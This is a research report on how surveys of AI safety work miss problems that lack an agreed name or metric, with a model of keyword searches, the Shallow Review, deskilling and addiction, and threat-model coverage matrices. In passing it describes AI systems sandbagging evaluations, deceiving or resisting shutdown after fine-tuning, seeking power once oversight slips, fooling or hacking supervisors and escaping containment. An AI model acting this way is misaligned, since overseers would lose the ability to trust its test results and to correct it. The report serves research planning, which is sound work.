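# Finding AI safety problems that have no agreed name or metric

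## What it means for a safety problem to lack a name or a metric

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of the field, uses the term only for technical work meant to keep future systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. Other writers also count harms from products already in use. The field is now too large for anyone to read in full. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) found more than 2,000 safety papers from 2025 at the leading AI conferences alone. Funders, governments and new researchers therefore rely on surveys, whose writers usually look up each problem by a word or phrase, and often by a benchmark or other indicator as well. A problem lacks a name when researchers share no term for it that could be used in a search or a list. It lacks a metric when they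 have no agreed test, benchmark or indicator for it. Surveys are likely to miss such a problem, even though it may be as dangerous as any other.

The dependence on names and metrics is easiest to see in medicine, which usually has both. *Quantifying the Lack of Scientific Interest in Neglected Tropical Diseases* (Vanderelst and Speybroeck, 2010) examines whether scientists study certain infections of poor countries less than they should. Vanderelst and Speybroeck searched two databases of scientific papers for the name of each disease and compared the number of hits with the disease's burden in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count the years people lose to illness, disability and early death. Only 13 of the diseases had a burden estimate from the World Health Organization. The study of neglect therefore had to leave out the others, and it could not have searched for a disease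 without a name. Vanderelst and Speybroeck also worried that a lack of research delays better estimates of a disease's burden, and that the low estimates then discourage further research.

### Four conditions that look alike from a distance

Someone who calls a safety problem "overlooked" may mean that nobody has noticed it, that people have noticed it but share no name for it, that it has a name but no accepted measure, or that it has both but few people work on it. Writers on the subject often conflate these conditions, which call for different remedies.

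Nobody can give an example of a problem that no one has noticed, but a problem that was noticed only recently can stand in for one. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a language model (training a finished model further) on one narrow antisocial task can make it misbehave broadly. It may deceive users, give harmful advice or resist shutdown, although nobody trained it to do any of that. The effect is now called emergent misalignment, and Arb Research listed it in 2025 as a new agenda that had quickly drawn a stream of work. A survey made before anyone had seen the effect could not have included it. Cases like this are a skewed sample, since they include only problems that somebody eventually noticed. One respondent to *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study of research priorities, thought that researchers might well detect abilities they already suspect in a model,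 but that abilities nobody anticipates could be much harder to identify.

Some people worry that those who hand their thinking to AI assistants will gradually lose the ability to do it themselves, but there is no agreed name for this problem. Chalkidis and Søgaard found several terms in use. "Cognitive offloading" means using an outside tool to lighten the load on working memory. "Cognitive debt" refers to long-term deficits that users may build up by skipping the effort that learning requires. "Deskilling" means the loss of a skill, and the title of their own paper adds "brainrot". The terms overlap, but offloading is a behaviour, and often a harmless one (an adult with a calculator), whereas deskilling is an outcome. A search for one term will miss work that uses another. Chalkidis and Søgaard found no paper on deskilling in the technical proceedings they searched, and a keyword search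 alone cannot show how much of this gap is due to a lack of work and how much to different vocabulary. This is a mild example, since a worry with four competing labels is easier to find than one with none, but any problem that can be cited in print already has at least a makeshift label.

AI addiction has a name but no accepted measure. Chalkidis and Søgaard report that one group of researchers has coined the term Generative AI Addiction Syndrome, but as of 2026 neither of the two standard diagnostic manuals, the ICD and the DSM, recognises the condition, and there are no epidemiological data on its extent. One team gave a questionnaire to 529 members of Chinese online communities. Another followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that those who spent more time with it tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent. But each study used its own measure, and without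 an agreed threshold nobody can say how many users are addicted or whether a new model has made the problem worse. Toxic language is easier to measure because annotators can mark it in the text and benchmarks can count it, whereas dependence grows across many conversations and shows in the user's life rather than in the output. Chalkidis and Søgaard call this difference "tangibility" and offer it as one reason AI addiction has been neglected, though they say their list of reasons rests largely on their own perception.

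Racial harm is a candidate for the last condition, in which a problem has a name and a measure but still gets little work. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites well-known measurements of it, including unequal error rates in face analysis and a deployed health algorithm's low rate of referring Black patients for care. Yet only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's survey mention race. Whether that counts as little work depends on whether the field includes AI ethics, whose conferences do study the subject. The low count is also partly a result of Silva's method, which put each paper into exactly one class and defined AI ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, so papers mainly about discrimination were not counted as safety papers. The survey therefore supports a narrower finding, that people who work on safety rarely bring up race even as a side issue.

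### Surveys, agendas and threat models

A portfolio survey is a study that maps what a research field works on. Some surveyors count papers. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched titles and abstracts for keywords, and Silva had a language model sort 69,290 papers into classes that Silva had defined. Arb Research lists bodies of work instead. Its reviewers collected more than 3,000 links, filtered them and sorted the rest under about 70 headings. O'Brien and colleagues had 53 experts rate entries from a fixed list of 105 research areas on a five-point scale. The experts rated importance and tractability, meaning the progress that an extra $10 million over two years would bring. They did not rate how much work each area already gets, so the scores don't show which areas are neglected. All these designs need categories that somebody has to supply. Arb Research's reviewers tried to have an AI system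 rework their categories from the papers upward, but the results were not very good, according to the *Methodology* of their Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety.

Many surveys use the research agenda as their unit, meaning a body of work that shares aims, methods or people. Arb Research's reviewers describe an agenda as an abstraction that spans many papers and organisations, and they admit that what holds one together may be something sociological about its leaders and collaborators. Agendas also vary greatly in coherence. Anthropic's work on "circuits", which tries to trace the mechanisms inside a model, has a recognisable programme. "Iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models after their main training, has no leader, though the reviewers estimate that it occupies more than 500 full-time staff. Because an agenda is a way of working rather than something that can go wrong,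 agendas do not correspond one to one with problems. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches agendas to an earlier author's list of problems. It links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 to the difficulty of building a system that accepts correction and shutdown. This kind of matching can reveal a problem that no agenda addresses only if the problem was already on the list.

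A threat model is an account of how a harm could come about, stated as causes, steps and conditions. One example, drawn mostly from O'Brien and colleagues, involves sandbagging, in which a model underperforms in tests of its dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer or regulator uses test results to decide whether to deploy a model that has a harmful ability. The model scores low, either because the developer built it that way (developers can have an incentive to understate abilities in order to meet regulatory standards) or because it acquired the tendency in some other way. The testers pass it, and the ability appears after deployment. Researchers can go through these steps and ask who is working on each. They may find a step that has no name and that nobody is working on, which a list of research agendas could not reveal. Many threat models first appear as stories about AI going wrong,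 and readers then have to extract the causes and conditions from the plot.

### Neglect

The word "neglected" has two common meanings. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Neglectedness*, last edited in 2022, equates a problem's neglectedness with the amount of resources currently going to it. By this absolute standard, any obscure question is highly neglected, even if it deserves little attention. Research on health policy generally uses "neglected" in a relative sense, to mean that a problem gets too little work for its importance. This meaning is more useful for finding gaps. If *w* is a problem's share of all the work in a field and *v* is its share of the total importance, the problem is neglected when *w*/*v* is well below 1.

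Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, applied this idea to 8.6 million articles, measuring importance in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). They found that the mismatch between research and disease burden shrank by about half between 1999 and 2019. When they recalculated the trend holding the distribution of research at its 1999 level, the decline was almost exactly the same. Scientists had hardly changed what they studied, but the burden had shifted towards the diseases they were already studying. A problem can therefore become more or less neglected without any change in the number of papers on it.

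A low count alone therefore does not show neglect, and a high one does not rule it out. In the data of Vanderelst and Speybroeck, leprosy has more papers than polio, but its estimated burden is also more than five times as large. The comparison is harder in AI safety, which has no counterpart to the DALY. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists 6 papers under tests for knowledge of biological and chemical weapons and 34 under tests of capabilities in general. This does not show that weapons tests are neglected, since the topic is narrower and Chalkidis and Søgaard found that AI companies have given growing attention to such threats in their technical documents. The nearest substitute for a measure of importance is an expert rating, like those O'Brien and colleagues collected. Their experts gave tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers 4.67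 out of 5, but that rating came from only three people, too few to support a claim of neglect. The question they answered also favours sudden disasters, because it asked about harm of more than 100 deaths or $10 billion, and a slow loss of skill across a population is hard to score in those terms.

Even real neglect needs an explanation before anyone acts on it. *Neglectedness is not enough*, a post on the same forum, argues that neglect is a sign of a promising problem only when its cause has nothing to do with the problem's relevance or tractability. People may be ignoring a problem because it does not matter or because nobody can make progress on it. This condition is hard for unmeasured problems to meet, because if the lack of a metric keeps researchers away, it also makes the work difficult. In that case, the sensible first step is to build a metric.

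### Legible and illegible problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers find it obvious or can easily understand it, and so are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy one, until the problem is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well go ahead with deployment before it is solved. Dai describes the two as ends of a spectrum and argues about which kind researchers should work on.

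The definition makes one claim about understanding and another about behaviour. Several commenters accepted the first but doubted the second. One questioned whether visible problems stop anybody, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal with its "MechaHitler" output. The distinction is still useful if it is limited to understanding.

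A problem can have a name and still be "illegible", as Dai's own examples show. Days after the essay, Dai posted a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, whose first entries include probability theory, decision theory and metaethics. These are established, named subjects, but it is still unclear to a minister or a chief executive why an open question in metaethics should bear on the release of an AI system. At the end of the list, Dai names another problem, the philosophical competence of AI systems, and judges it "largely still illegible and hence neglected". A problem can also be easy to understand without having an agreed name. Most people can grasp at once that relying on an AI assistant may wear down a skill, and the press has covered the worry widely, but researchers have not yet settled on a term for it.

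The two properties tend to go together. Dai expects problems that are obscure to leaders to be obscure to researchers and funders as well, and Arb Research's reviewers concede that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems". But they use "legible" slightly differently, to mean that somebody could already write a paper on the problem, whatever a policymaker might make of it. A problem can be legible in their sense but not in Dai's, so it matters who the problem is supposed to be legible to.

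We can learn a lot about where to look for a problem from how surveys miss it, so this report starts with the problems that keyword counts and lists of agendas leave out. It then covers ways to search, which include comparing threat models and failure stories with existing research, asking experts what is missing from a list, and reading published work for results that nobody can explain. Somebody still has to check that each candidate is new, real and neglected. Some problems will escape every search, so it is worth estimating how many there are, even roughly. Naming and measuring come last because they change how researchers and funders treat a problem.

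## How keyword counts and agenda lists lose unnamed problems

A paper adds to a survey's count for a safety problem only if the surveyors search a source that includes it, it matches one of their search terms, they judge it relevant and they file it under a heading that fits. A paper on a problem with no agreed name is less likely to meet each of these conditions than a paper on a well-named one. The differences multiply, so two problems with equally large literatures can end up with very different counts.

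### From paper to count

A problem can be lost when the keyword list is drawn up, before anyone runs a search. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. They read several basic surveys of the two fields, drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and used them to pick out the relevant papers from 102,329 published at twelve conferences. This method is sensible, but a topic that the earlier surveys left out will supply no keywords, so the omission can pass from one survey to the next without anyone intending it.

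A computer then looks for the terms in each paper, often only in the title and abstract. Research on medical literature searches suggests how much an agreed name helps. Medical databases use a standard list of index terms, the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), so a searcher can find papers on a disease whatever the authors called it. *MeSH Term Suggestion for Systematic Review Literature Search* (2021) found that removing these terms from search queries lowered recall, the share of relevant papers that a search finds, in every dataset. Removing them also raised precision, the share of the papers found that are relevant.

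AI safety has no comparable index. The closest is the Association for Computing Machinery's broad classification of computing topics. Chalkidis and Søgaard classified their own paper, on the loss of human skills and addiction to chatbots, under artificial intelligence, technology policy, and human and societal aspects of security and privacy. Someone looking for work on skill loss probably wouldn't look under any of these headings.

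Authors who lack a term for a problem have to describe it in ordinary words, which make poor search terms. Chalkidis and Søgaard avoided "bias" as a keyword for unfair treatment because AI papers use it so often in a technical sense. Dropping such words removes irrelevant papers but also some relevant ones. Boolean queries, which join terms with "and", "or" and "not", also cannot specify which term is the subject and which is the object, according to *Academic information retrieval using citation clusters* (2022). A query for "skill" and "degradation" will match both a paper on a robot that forgets what it learned and one on people who lose skills because of an AI system.

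Roytburg and Miller then used a language model to classify each paper that matched a keyword as relevant to the study or not. This filter left 6,442 papers, about 6% of the original collection. It could remove papers that matched by accident, but safety papers that contained none of the keywords never reached it.

Silva and Oduro avoided that loss by having a language model classify every paper, without a keyword search first. Papers can still be lost during classification, because the model had to apply the definitions they gave it. Their scheme puts robustness and uncertainty in narrow or deployed models under "reliability", whereas Roytburg and Miller describe robustness as a traditional concern of AI safety. A paper on making an image classifier more robust could therefore count as safety research in one survey but not in the other.

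Finally, each paper has to be assigned to a category. Roytburg and Miller divided the number of safety keywords a paper matched by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matched. Papers that scored 1 were classed as pure safety, papers that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the 609 papers in between as mixed. Keywords had also been used to help select papers for the study.

A simple formula describes the whole process. Let *N* be the number of papers that exist on a problem. Let *s* be the chance that such a paper is in the sources searched, *r* the chance that it then matches a search term, *f* the chance that it then passes the relevance filter, and *c* the chance that it then ends up under the problem's own heading. The expected count is

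*N* × *s* × *r* × *f* × *c*.

The numbers below are invented. They describe two problems with 100 papers each, one with an agreed name and one without.

| Step | Named problem: chance | Papers left | Unnamed problem: chance | Papers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that exist | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| In the sources searched (*s*) | 0.80 | 80 | 0.80 | 80 |
| Matches a search term (*r*) | 0.90 | 72 | 0.25 | 20 |
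| Passes the relevance filter (*f*) | 0.90 | 65 | 0.60 | 12 |
| Goes under the right heading (*c*) | 0.90 | 58 | 0.25 | 3 |

A paper on the unnamed problem has at least a one in four chance of surviving each step, but only 3% of these papers survive all the steps. A reader of the finished survey would think the named problem gets about 19 times as much work, when the two get the same amount.

A survey can miss a small literature entirely. If each problem had only 20 papers, the expected counts would be about 12 for the named problem and 0.6 for the unnamed one. Assuming the survey catches or misses each paper independently, the chance that it finds none on the unnamed problem is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. In practice, papers on one problem often share some vocabulary, so a search tends to catch or miss them together, which makes a count of zero even more likely.

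The formula doesn't account for irrelevant papers included by mistake, which inflate the count. A surveyor also can't use it to estimate the true amount of work without knowing the chances that a relevant paper reaches the survey. Ten papers in a survey would suggest about 17 in total at the named problem's survival rate, but more than 300 at the unnamed problem's rate.

### Two opposite errors

Even when a problem is on a surveyor's list, the search can miss much of the work on it because that work uses different words. The problem then looks more neglected than it is. This false gap may lead a funder to pay people to start a literature that already exists.

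When a problem is not on the list, it has no count, so its neglect does not show up. The survey may still include some papers on the problem, but under neighbouring headings, which then look better covered than they are. If the survey in the table had no heading for the unnamed problem, the 12 papers that passed the relevance filter would go under other headings, and a neighbouring topic with 40 papers of its own might end up with 52.

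A surveyor can correct a false gap by searching more sources with more terms, but this won't add a heading that is missing from the list. A thorough search for a fixed list of topics may even make people more confident that the list is complete. Outsiders can also notice a false gap more easily, because a researcher who sees a count of zero for a topic can object and produce the missing papers. When a topic isn't on the list, there is no count to dispute.

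Either error could affect deskilling, the loss of human skills through reliance on AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard listed deskilling as a topic, so their count of zero might be partly a false gap. Arb Research's annual review has no heading for deskilling, so its readers cannot tell whether the problem gets little work or a lot.

### What the Shallow Review catches and misses

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers the year to 30 November 2025. The reviewers call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. They wrote it to help people find their way around the field, not to measure neglect. But its omissions matter because a list of everything people are working on is an obvious place to look for neglected problems.

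According to its methodology page, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety collected every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract. It added all the papers of about 120 AI safety researchers, all posts on the Alignment Forum, and all posts about AI on LessWrong, a related discussion site. It also used four other people's collections of links, a year of unsystematic reading on Twitter, and several conference and workshop pages.

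The reviewers' search terms name the field rather than particular problems, so a paper on an unnamed problem can still be included if its author calls it AI safety research. The list of 120 researchers brings in their papers whatever words they use. The reviewers also searched for "steerability", which they describe as a competing term that academics use. The search is most likely to miss outsiders. For example, a psychologist who studies how chatbots affect memory may never use any of the three terms, post on either forum or appear on the list of researchers.

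The reviewers give two sets of figures for the links they collected and kept. One has more than 2,000 links in the raw scrape and about 700 in the review. The other has 3,300 candidate links and a final list of about 800. These figures suggest that they kept roughly a quarter to a third of the links, but the share is approximate because they added many links by hand. A low share is not in itself a fault, since searching for "alignment" also returned irrelevant papers, such as those on sequence indexing.

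Comparing editions shows how much a count depends on the effort behind it. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The reviewers estimate that the field is growing by around 20% a year. If the amount of relevant work grew at that rate, the list would have gone from 300 links to 360. The remaining increase, by a factor of about 2.2, would have come from finding more of the existing work or including more kinds of it. The reviewers write that they "looked harder", but someone who saw only the totals could conclude that the field had nearly tripled in a year.

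A language model did the first round of filtering and suggested headings. The reviewers told it to filter conservatively, found that it still made "systematic omissions", and reclassified the links by hand. But they reviewed only the links the model had kept, so a paper it had wrongly removed could return only if a reviewer already knew about it or found it elsewhere.

Systematic omissions do more damage than random ones. A filter that drops one relevant paper in ten at random shrinks every topic by about the same proportion, so the topics can still be compared fairly. But a filter that tends to drop papers that do not sound like safety research may remove most of the literature on an unnamed problem. The reviewers do not describe which papers their model tended to omit, so it is unclear how much this happened.

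The use of language models also introduced false titles into Arb Research's review. A commenter from AE Studio, whose work the review listed under "Neglected Approaches", pointed out that all three titles in the entry were invented, although the links led to real work. The number of outputs was right, but a reader searching the review for the real titles would not have found them.

#### About 70 headings

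The reviewers drafted their headings from the previous year's list, their own expertise and the first papers they had collected. As they worked through the links, they split and merged many of these headings, ending with about 70. The 2025 edition has new sections on better training data, on written specifications of how a model should behave and on settings with many agents. But a group of papers gets a heading only if somebody notices that they belong together.

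Software could in principle help find unnamed problems by grouping papers with similar content and leaving people to name the groups. The reviewers tried automated clustering and also had an AI system revise the headings, but neither worked well. They do not explain why, and they are considering more specialised methods, so it is too early to rule out clustering. Even a good method would need several papers with something recognisable in common, though, and it could easily put six papers that describe the same problem in different vocabularies into six different groups.

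The same paper can appear under more than one heading. *Agentic Misalignment*, an Anthropic study of language models as insider threats, appears four times in the review: once in the section on Anthropic, once in the section on tests for scheming (where a model pursues a hidden goal while pretending to comply), and twice in the list of attempts to provoke bad behaviour in current models. In the formula, *c* is then the average number of times a paper appears under the headings being counted, and it can be greater than 1. Repeated listings tend to favour problems with well-established names, because a paper on such a problem may clearly fit under several headings.

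Other work ends up in a catch-all section called "Other evals", which contains 20 outputs that test models for assorted properties. One is a paper by Myra Cheng and colleagues whose title says that sycophantic AI promotes dependence. In another, Jared Moore and colleagues argue that language models cannot safely replace mental health providers. Both papers passed the search and the filter, but the review has no heading for dependence or mental health under which a reader could count them. Catch-all sections are a good place to start looking for problems that lack a heading, because their contents have already proved hard to classify.

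#### What the reviewers left out on purpose

The reviewers covered only technical work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most tasks. They excluded misuse, policy, strategy, AI rights, general tests of capability, and what they call "resilience and indirect risk". A gradual loss of human skill would probably count as an indirect risk, so a review with this scope would be likely to leave it out even if the search worked perfectly. The reviewers state these limits, but a reader who sees only the list of headings may think no one has worked on the excluded topics.

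The reviewers also focused on papers and blog posts and left out most of what circulates in private documents and chat groups. This probably excludes unnamed problems more than others, because people often discuss a vague worry informally before they can write a paper about it. The reviewers say they try to include such early work but usually fail, which is why they admit that they mostly capture what is already legible.

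The reviewers sent the draft to ten friends in AI safety, then asked 50 technical researchers to quickly review it, focusing on their own expertise. They also asked people working on most of the agendas without public outputs that year whether anything was missing. These checks are good at finding papers missing from an existing heading but are less likely to reveal a missing heading, because an expert who looks at one specialty may not notice what lies between specialties. Surveys that ask experts to rate a fixed list of topics have a similar weakness.

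### A keyword search for deskilling and addiction

Chalkidis and Søgaard began with two problems that they thought researchers were overlooking, rather than mapping the field to look for gaps. They tried to show this by searching documents on seven companies' language models from 2022 to 2025, and then the proceedings of the leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences for the same years.

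At those conferences, they found 10 papers on threats to cognition and mental health among about 18,000 published in 2025, a year in which they counted more than 2,000 safety papers. They found no papers on deskilling and only two on addiction, one of which dates from 2023. The company documents also contained little on either problem.

They checked the matches in the company documents by hand, but they could not do the same for thousands of conference papers. For those they used narrower phrases, such as "child abuse" instead of "child", to keep out irrelevant results. They do not list all of these phrases, but their appendix gives the basic vocabulary. The right-hand column below adds other wordings that contain none of the terms for that topic.

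| Topic | Search terms | Examples of wordings that would not match |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | offload, deskill, skill degradation | de-skilling, skill loss, skill formation, critical thinking, cognitive debt |
| Addiction | addiction, over-reliance, addictive, dopamine, dependence | overreliance, addicted, dependency, compulsive use |
| Mental health | mental, psychological, emotional, well-being | wellbeing, loneliness, psychosocial effects |
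| Cognition | cognition, cognitive | memory, attention, critical thinking |

Some of these gaps involve only a hyphen or a word ending, but others could cause a search to miss a lot of work. The eight works that Chalkidis and Søgaard describe on how AI tools affect people's thinking, learning or skills allow a rough test. Only two have titles that match the search terms for deskilling: one on "cognitive offloading" and one on "deskilling" among doctors who perform colonoscopies. A third, on students' "over-reliance" on chatbots, would match a term for addiction instead. The other five have titles about critical thinking, cognitive debt, new skills, skill formation and learning outcomes, and these contain no term from either list.

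This test is stricter than the real search, which also covered abstracts. A paper called *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* might well mention offloading in its abstract. But the test shows how unsettled the vocabulary is, even among works that Chalkidis and Søgaard consider relevant to the same problem. Matching titles works better for addiction. They describe three studies of it and the paper that coined the term Generative AI Addiction Syndrome, and three of the four titles contain the word "addiction".

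The placement of "over-reliance" also affects the counts. Chalkidis and Søgaard regard over-reliance as a cause of both addiction and deskilling, but list the term only under addiction. A paper warning that over-reliance on AI weakens people's skills would therefore be counted under addiction instead of deskilling, unless it also used a deskilling term.

The keywords may partly reflect what companies already talk about, because Chalkidis and Søgaard developed them by reading the company documents. Companies write a lot about whether their models get facts right, and factuality has seven keywords, including "truthful", "misinformation" and "fake news". Deskilling, which companies write very little about, has three. That list may be as good as the sources allowed, but its length gives papers fewer chances to match.

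None of this proves that a broader search would have found many more papers. The eight works on skills and thinking appeared in journals of medicine, education and social science, at a conference on human–computer interaction, or as preprints, and none appeared at the main technical conferences that Chalkidis and Søgaard searched. Their absence from those conferences supports the claim that the technical AI community pays little attention to deskilling. It does not support the broader claim that hardly anyone studies it, because the search had almost no chance of reaching the work that exists (*s* in the formula was close to zero). Chalkidis and Søgaard describe their search as an approximation of general trends, not an exhaustive count.

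Researchers can search more widely, without guessing the right words, by following citations. *Academic information retrieval using citation clusters* tests a method that groups documents by their citation links and lets a searcher select whole groups. For one medical review, the method found a relevant document that the original Boolean query had missed. The researchers also compared the common phrases in that document's group with the query and found a useful search term that the review's authors had probably not considered. Someone studying deskilling could start from the eight works above, look at what they cite and what cites them, and collect the terms used there. But this depends on researchers knowing about one another's work, and people who lack a common name for their problem are less likely to find and cite each other.

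#### Five explanations for the imbalance

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons why companies and researchers concentrate on other risks. Companies have to obey the law, and existing rules cover discrimination and illegal content, among other things. Companies also have a commercial reason to make a product that gets facts right and does not insult people, because customers want one, whereas an assistant that tells people to take a break loses traffic.

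Another reason they give is that deskilling and addiction are not very tangible. A related reason is what they call low-hanging fruit. Academics need to publish, and they can make quicker progress on a problem that has annotated data than on one that requires following a user across many conversations. Finally, they argue that industry has captured academic research. Companies have the money, the computing power and much of the talent, so university researchers tend to examine or improve what companies are already working on.

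All five explanations are plausible, but Chalkidis and Søgaard did not test them and offer them largely as their own perception. Some would be hard to tell apart. Researchers might avoid a problem that has no benchmark because the harm is intangible or because they want quick publications, and the counts would look the same either way.

The legal explanation is easier to test. In 2026 China's internet regulator issued measures on human-like AI services that, according to Chalkidis and Søgaard, include limits on usage time and assessments of mental risk. If companies mainly follow the law, Chinese developers should soon write more about dependence in their documents than American developers do. The paper itself contains some evidence against the argument about academic capture. Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability that welcomes critical work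 on AI, and found broadly the same priorities there. Industry may influence even its critics, or the similarity may have another cause, such as search terms that miss the same papers everywhere.

#### Searching for a problem that has no word

Chalkidis and Søgaard could run their search only because they already had the words "deskilling" and "addiction", which were in use long before chatbots. They could suspect that researchers were neglecting these problems, list some terms and count the results. Their list may be incomplete, but other people can now dispute the count by suggesting better terms.

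People who let an assistant write their apologies might slowly become worse at recognising when they owe one. This example is invented, but if it were real, there would be no obvious term to search for. "Apology" would probably bring up papers on chatbots that apologise for their own mistakes, and "social skills" would match papers on many other topics. A surveyor would have to think of the problem before noticing that the search terms were inadequate, and adding synonyms or papers to the search would not help them think of it.

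## Comparing threat models and failure stories with research coverage

Going through a failure story step by step can turn up problems that nobody would think to search for. A researcher can do this systematically with a coverage matrix, a table with the story's events as rows and research agendas as columns. The researcher marks each cell where the agenda's work would prevent or reveal the event. A row with few or no marks may indicate a neglected problem, whether or not the problem has a name.

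### Building the matrix

Some stories suit this purpose better than others. Rohin Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* divides a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build a powerful AI system, and a risk model, which explains how that system leads to catastrophe. A story without a development model yields rows only about the ending, when it may be too late for research to help. Google DeepMind's alignment team looked for this weakness, among others, when it compared ten threat models in *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), the companion to *Clarifying AI X-risk*. The team judged each threat model by how well it helps researchers think of projects and rank them. It complained that a long report by Joseph Carlsmith never explains how the dangerous systems come to exist, and that concrete research questions are hard to derive from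 it.

The next task is to split the story into the steps and assumptions it depends on. Carlsmith did this for his own argument by listing six claims that must all be true for power-seeking AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each claim a probability and multiplied them to get about 5%. A coverage matrix doesn't need the probabilities, but it does rely on the argument failing if any one claim is false. One claim is that people will have strong incentives to build the dangerous kind of system. It should have a row, just as the claims about the systems themselves do, because removing the incentives would also prevent the disaster.

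Storytellers often leave such assumptions unstated, but Ajeya Cotra, whose story is also among the ten, states hers. In her story, a company trains a model called Alex on many tasks with human feedback. Alex learns how its training works, behaves well while people are in control, and seeks power once their control slips. Cotra assumes that companies are racing each other, that the training method keeps working at larger scales, and that companies take only the most basic precautions. If the rows covered only what Alex does, the matrix would have no place for research on making companies more careful.

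Each row should describe an event, such as "the people checking an AI system's plan approve it without understanding it", rather than a research topic, such as "interpretability". Topics are named after work people are already doing, so a list of topics would leave out any problem that nobody studies. An event also gives the coders (the people who fill in the matrix) a definite question: if this research succeeded, would it stop the event, or let somebody notice it in time?

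Coders should record prevention and detection separately. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, may reveal a harmful plan but doesn't stop the model from forming one. Arb Research points out that it works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. A table row with five agendas looks well covered, but if all five depend on that condition, one change in how models reason could defeat them all.

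#### Who codes, and how far they agree

At least two people should code the matrix independently using written definitions, preferably people who didn't write the story. Researchers can also assess their own work with the X-Risk Sheet, a form from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) for analysing how a safety paper bears on existential risk. They know the work best, but they also have a reason to claim that it helps with many problems.

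Researchers sometimes claim less for their work than reviewers do. Arb Research's *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024* (2024) linked the agenda "Altair agent foundations" to a problem about humans bargaining with superintelligent systems. The researcher behind the agenda rejected that code in a comment on the review, saying the work was meant to help people understand such problems by formalising them, so that people could avoid or postpone them or other agendas could solve them. A yes-or-no code cannot record this kind of indirect help.

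The share of cells on which two coders agree is a misleading measure, because most cells in a coverage matrix are empty and the coders will agree about most of those. A better measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cells on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each placed the same number of marks at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

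Suppose two coders each mark 128 of the 910 cells in a matrix of 70 agendas and 13 rows. (These are roughly the dimensions of Arb Research's matrix, but the second coder is invented.) If only half of their marks coincide, they still agree on 86% of the cells, because both leave 718 empty. They would agree on 76% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.42.

A high kappa is weak evidence that the coders agree on the rows with few or no marks, which are the ones that matter here. Moving one mark from a row with 26 marks to an empty row barely changes kappa, but it removes the gap. The coders should therefore discuss each mark in the sparse rows and ask a third person to try to fill the empty ones.

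### Agendas against davidad's 13 problems

Arb Research's reviewers made a matrix of this kind for 2025, though not to find gaps. Its rows come from *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), by the researcher who writes as davidad. The list sets out 13 problems and explains how a single programme, Safeguarded AI, would solve each of them if the programme proved feasible. In Safeguarded AI, a powerful AI system proposes plans, people specify what a plan must and must not do, and mathematical methods check the plan against that specification.

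The table lists each problem in shortened form, with davidad's answers and the number of agendas that the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety links to it. A "pivotal process" is a course of action sufficient to prevent an AI catastrophe.

| Problem | davidad's proposed answer | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | Specify only the absence of catastrophe and a few limited tasks | 24 |
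| AI systems have reasons to resist correction and shutdown | Build in a shutdown timer instead of a button | 6 |
| Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities | Negotiate their aims internationally and control computing hardware | 1 |
| Goals misgeneralise in situations unlike training | Prove properties, or bounds on probabilities, for untested situations too | 29 |
| AI systems seek power whatever their final goals | Set limited tasks and penalise changes to the rest of the world | 8 |
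| Pivotal processes require plans too complex to understand | Have people check the specification and formal methods check the plan | 0 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | Audit specifications instead of rating apparent results | 26 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | Prove that the computing environment is secure | 13 |
| Humans cannot be full parties to a bargain among superintelligences | Keep the systems contained and extract only limited plans | 3 |
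| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | Do not rely on them for transformative tasks | 3 |
| Someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first | Limit and monitor computing power worldwide | 3 |
| A contained superintelligence gets out | Limit the complexity of plans and control physical access | 8 |
| Pivotal processes should be fair to everyone | Search for a bargain among all stakeholders | 4 |

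The counts add up to 128, and the three largest rows hold 79 of them, or about 62%. One agenda can appear in several rows, so these are counts of assignments rather than separate pieces of work. Sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, has 44 outputs in the review and appears in all three of the largest rows. "Mild optimisation", which aims to build systems that settle for a good enough result, has 4 outputs and appears once. Comparing the rows by number of papers or researchers might give quite different proportions.

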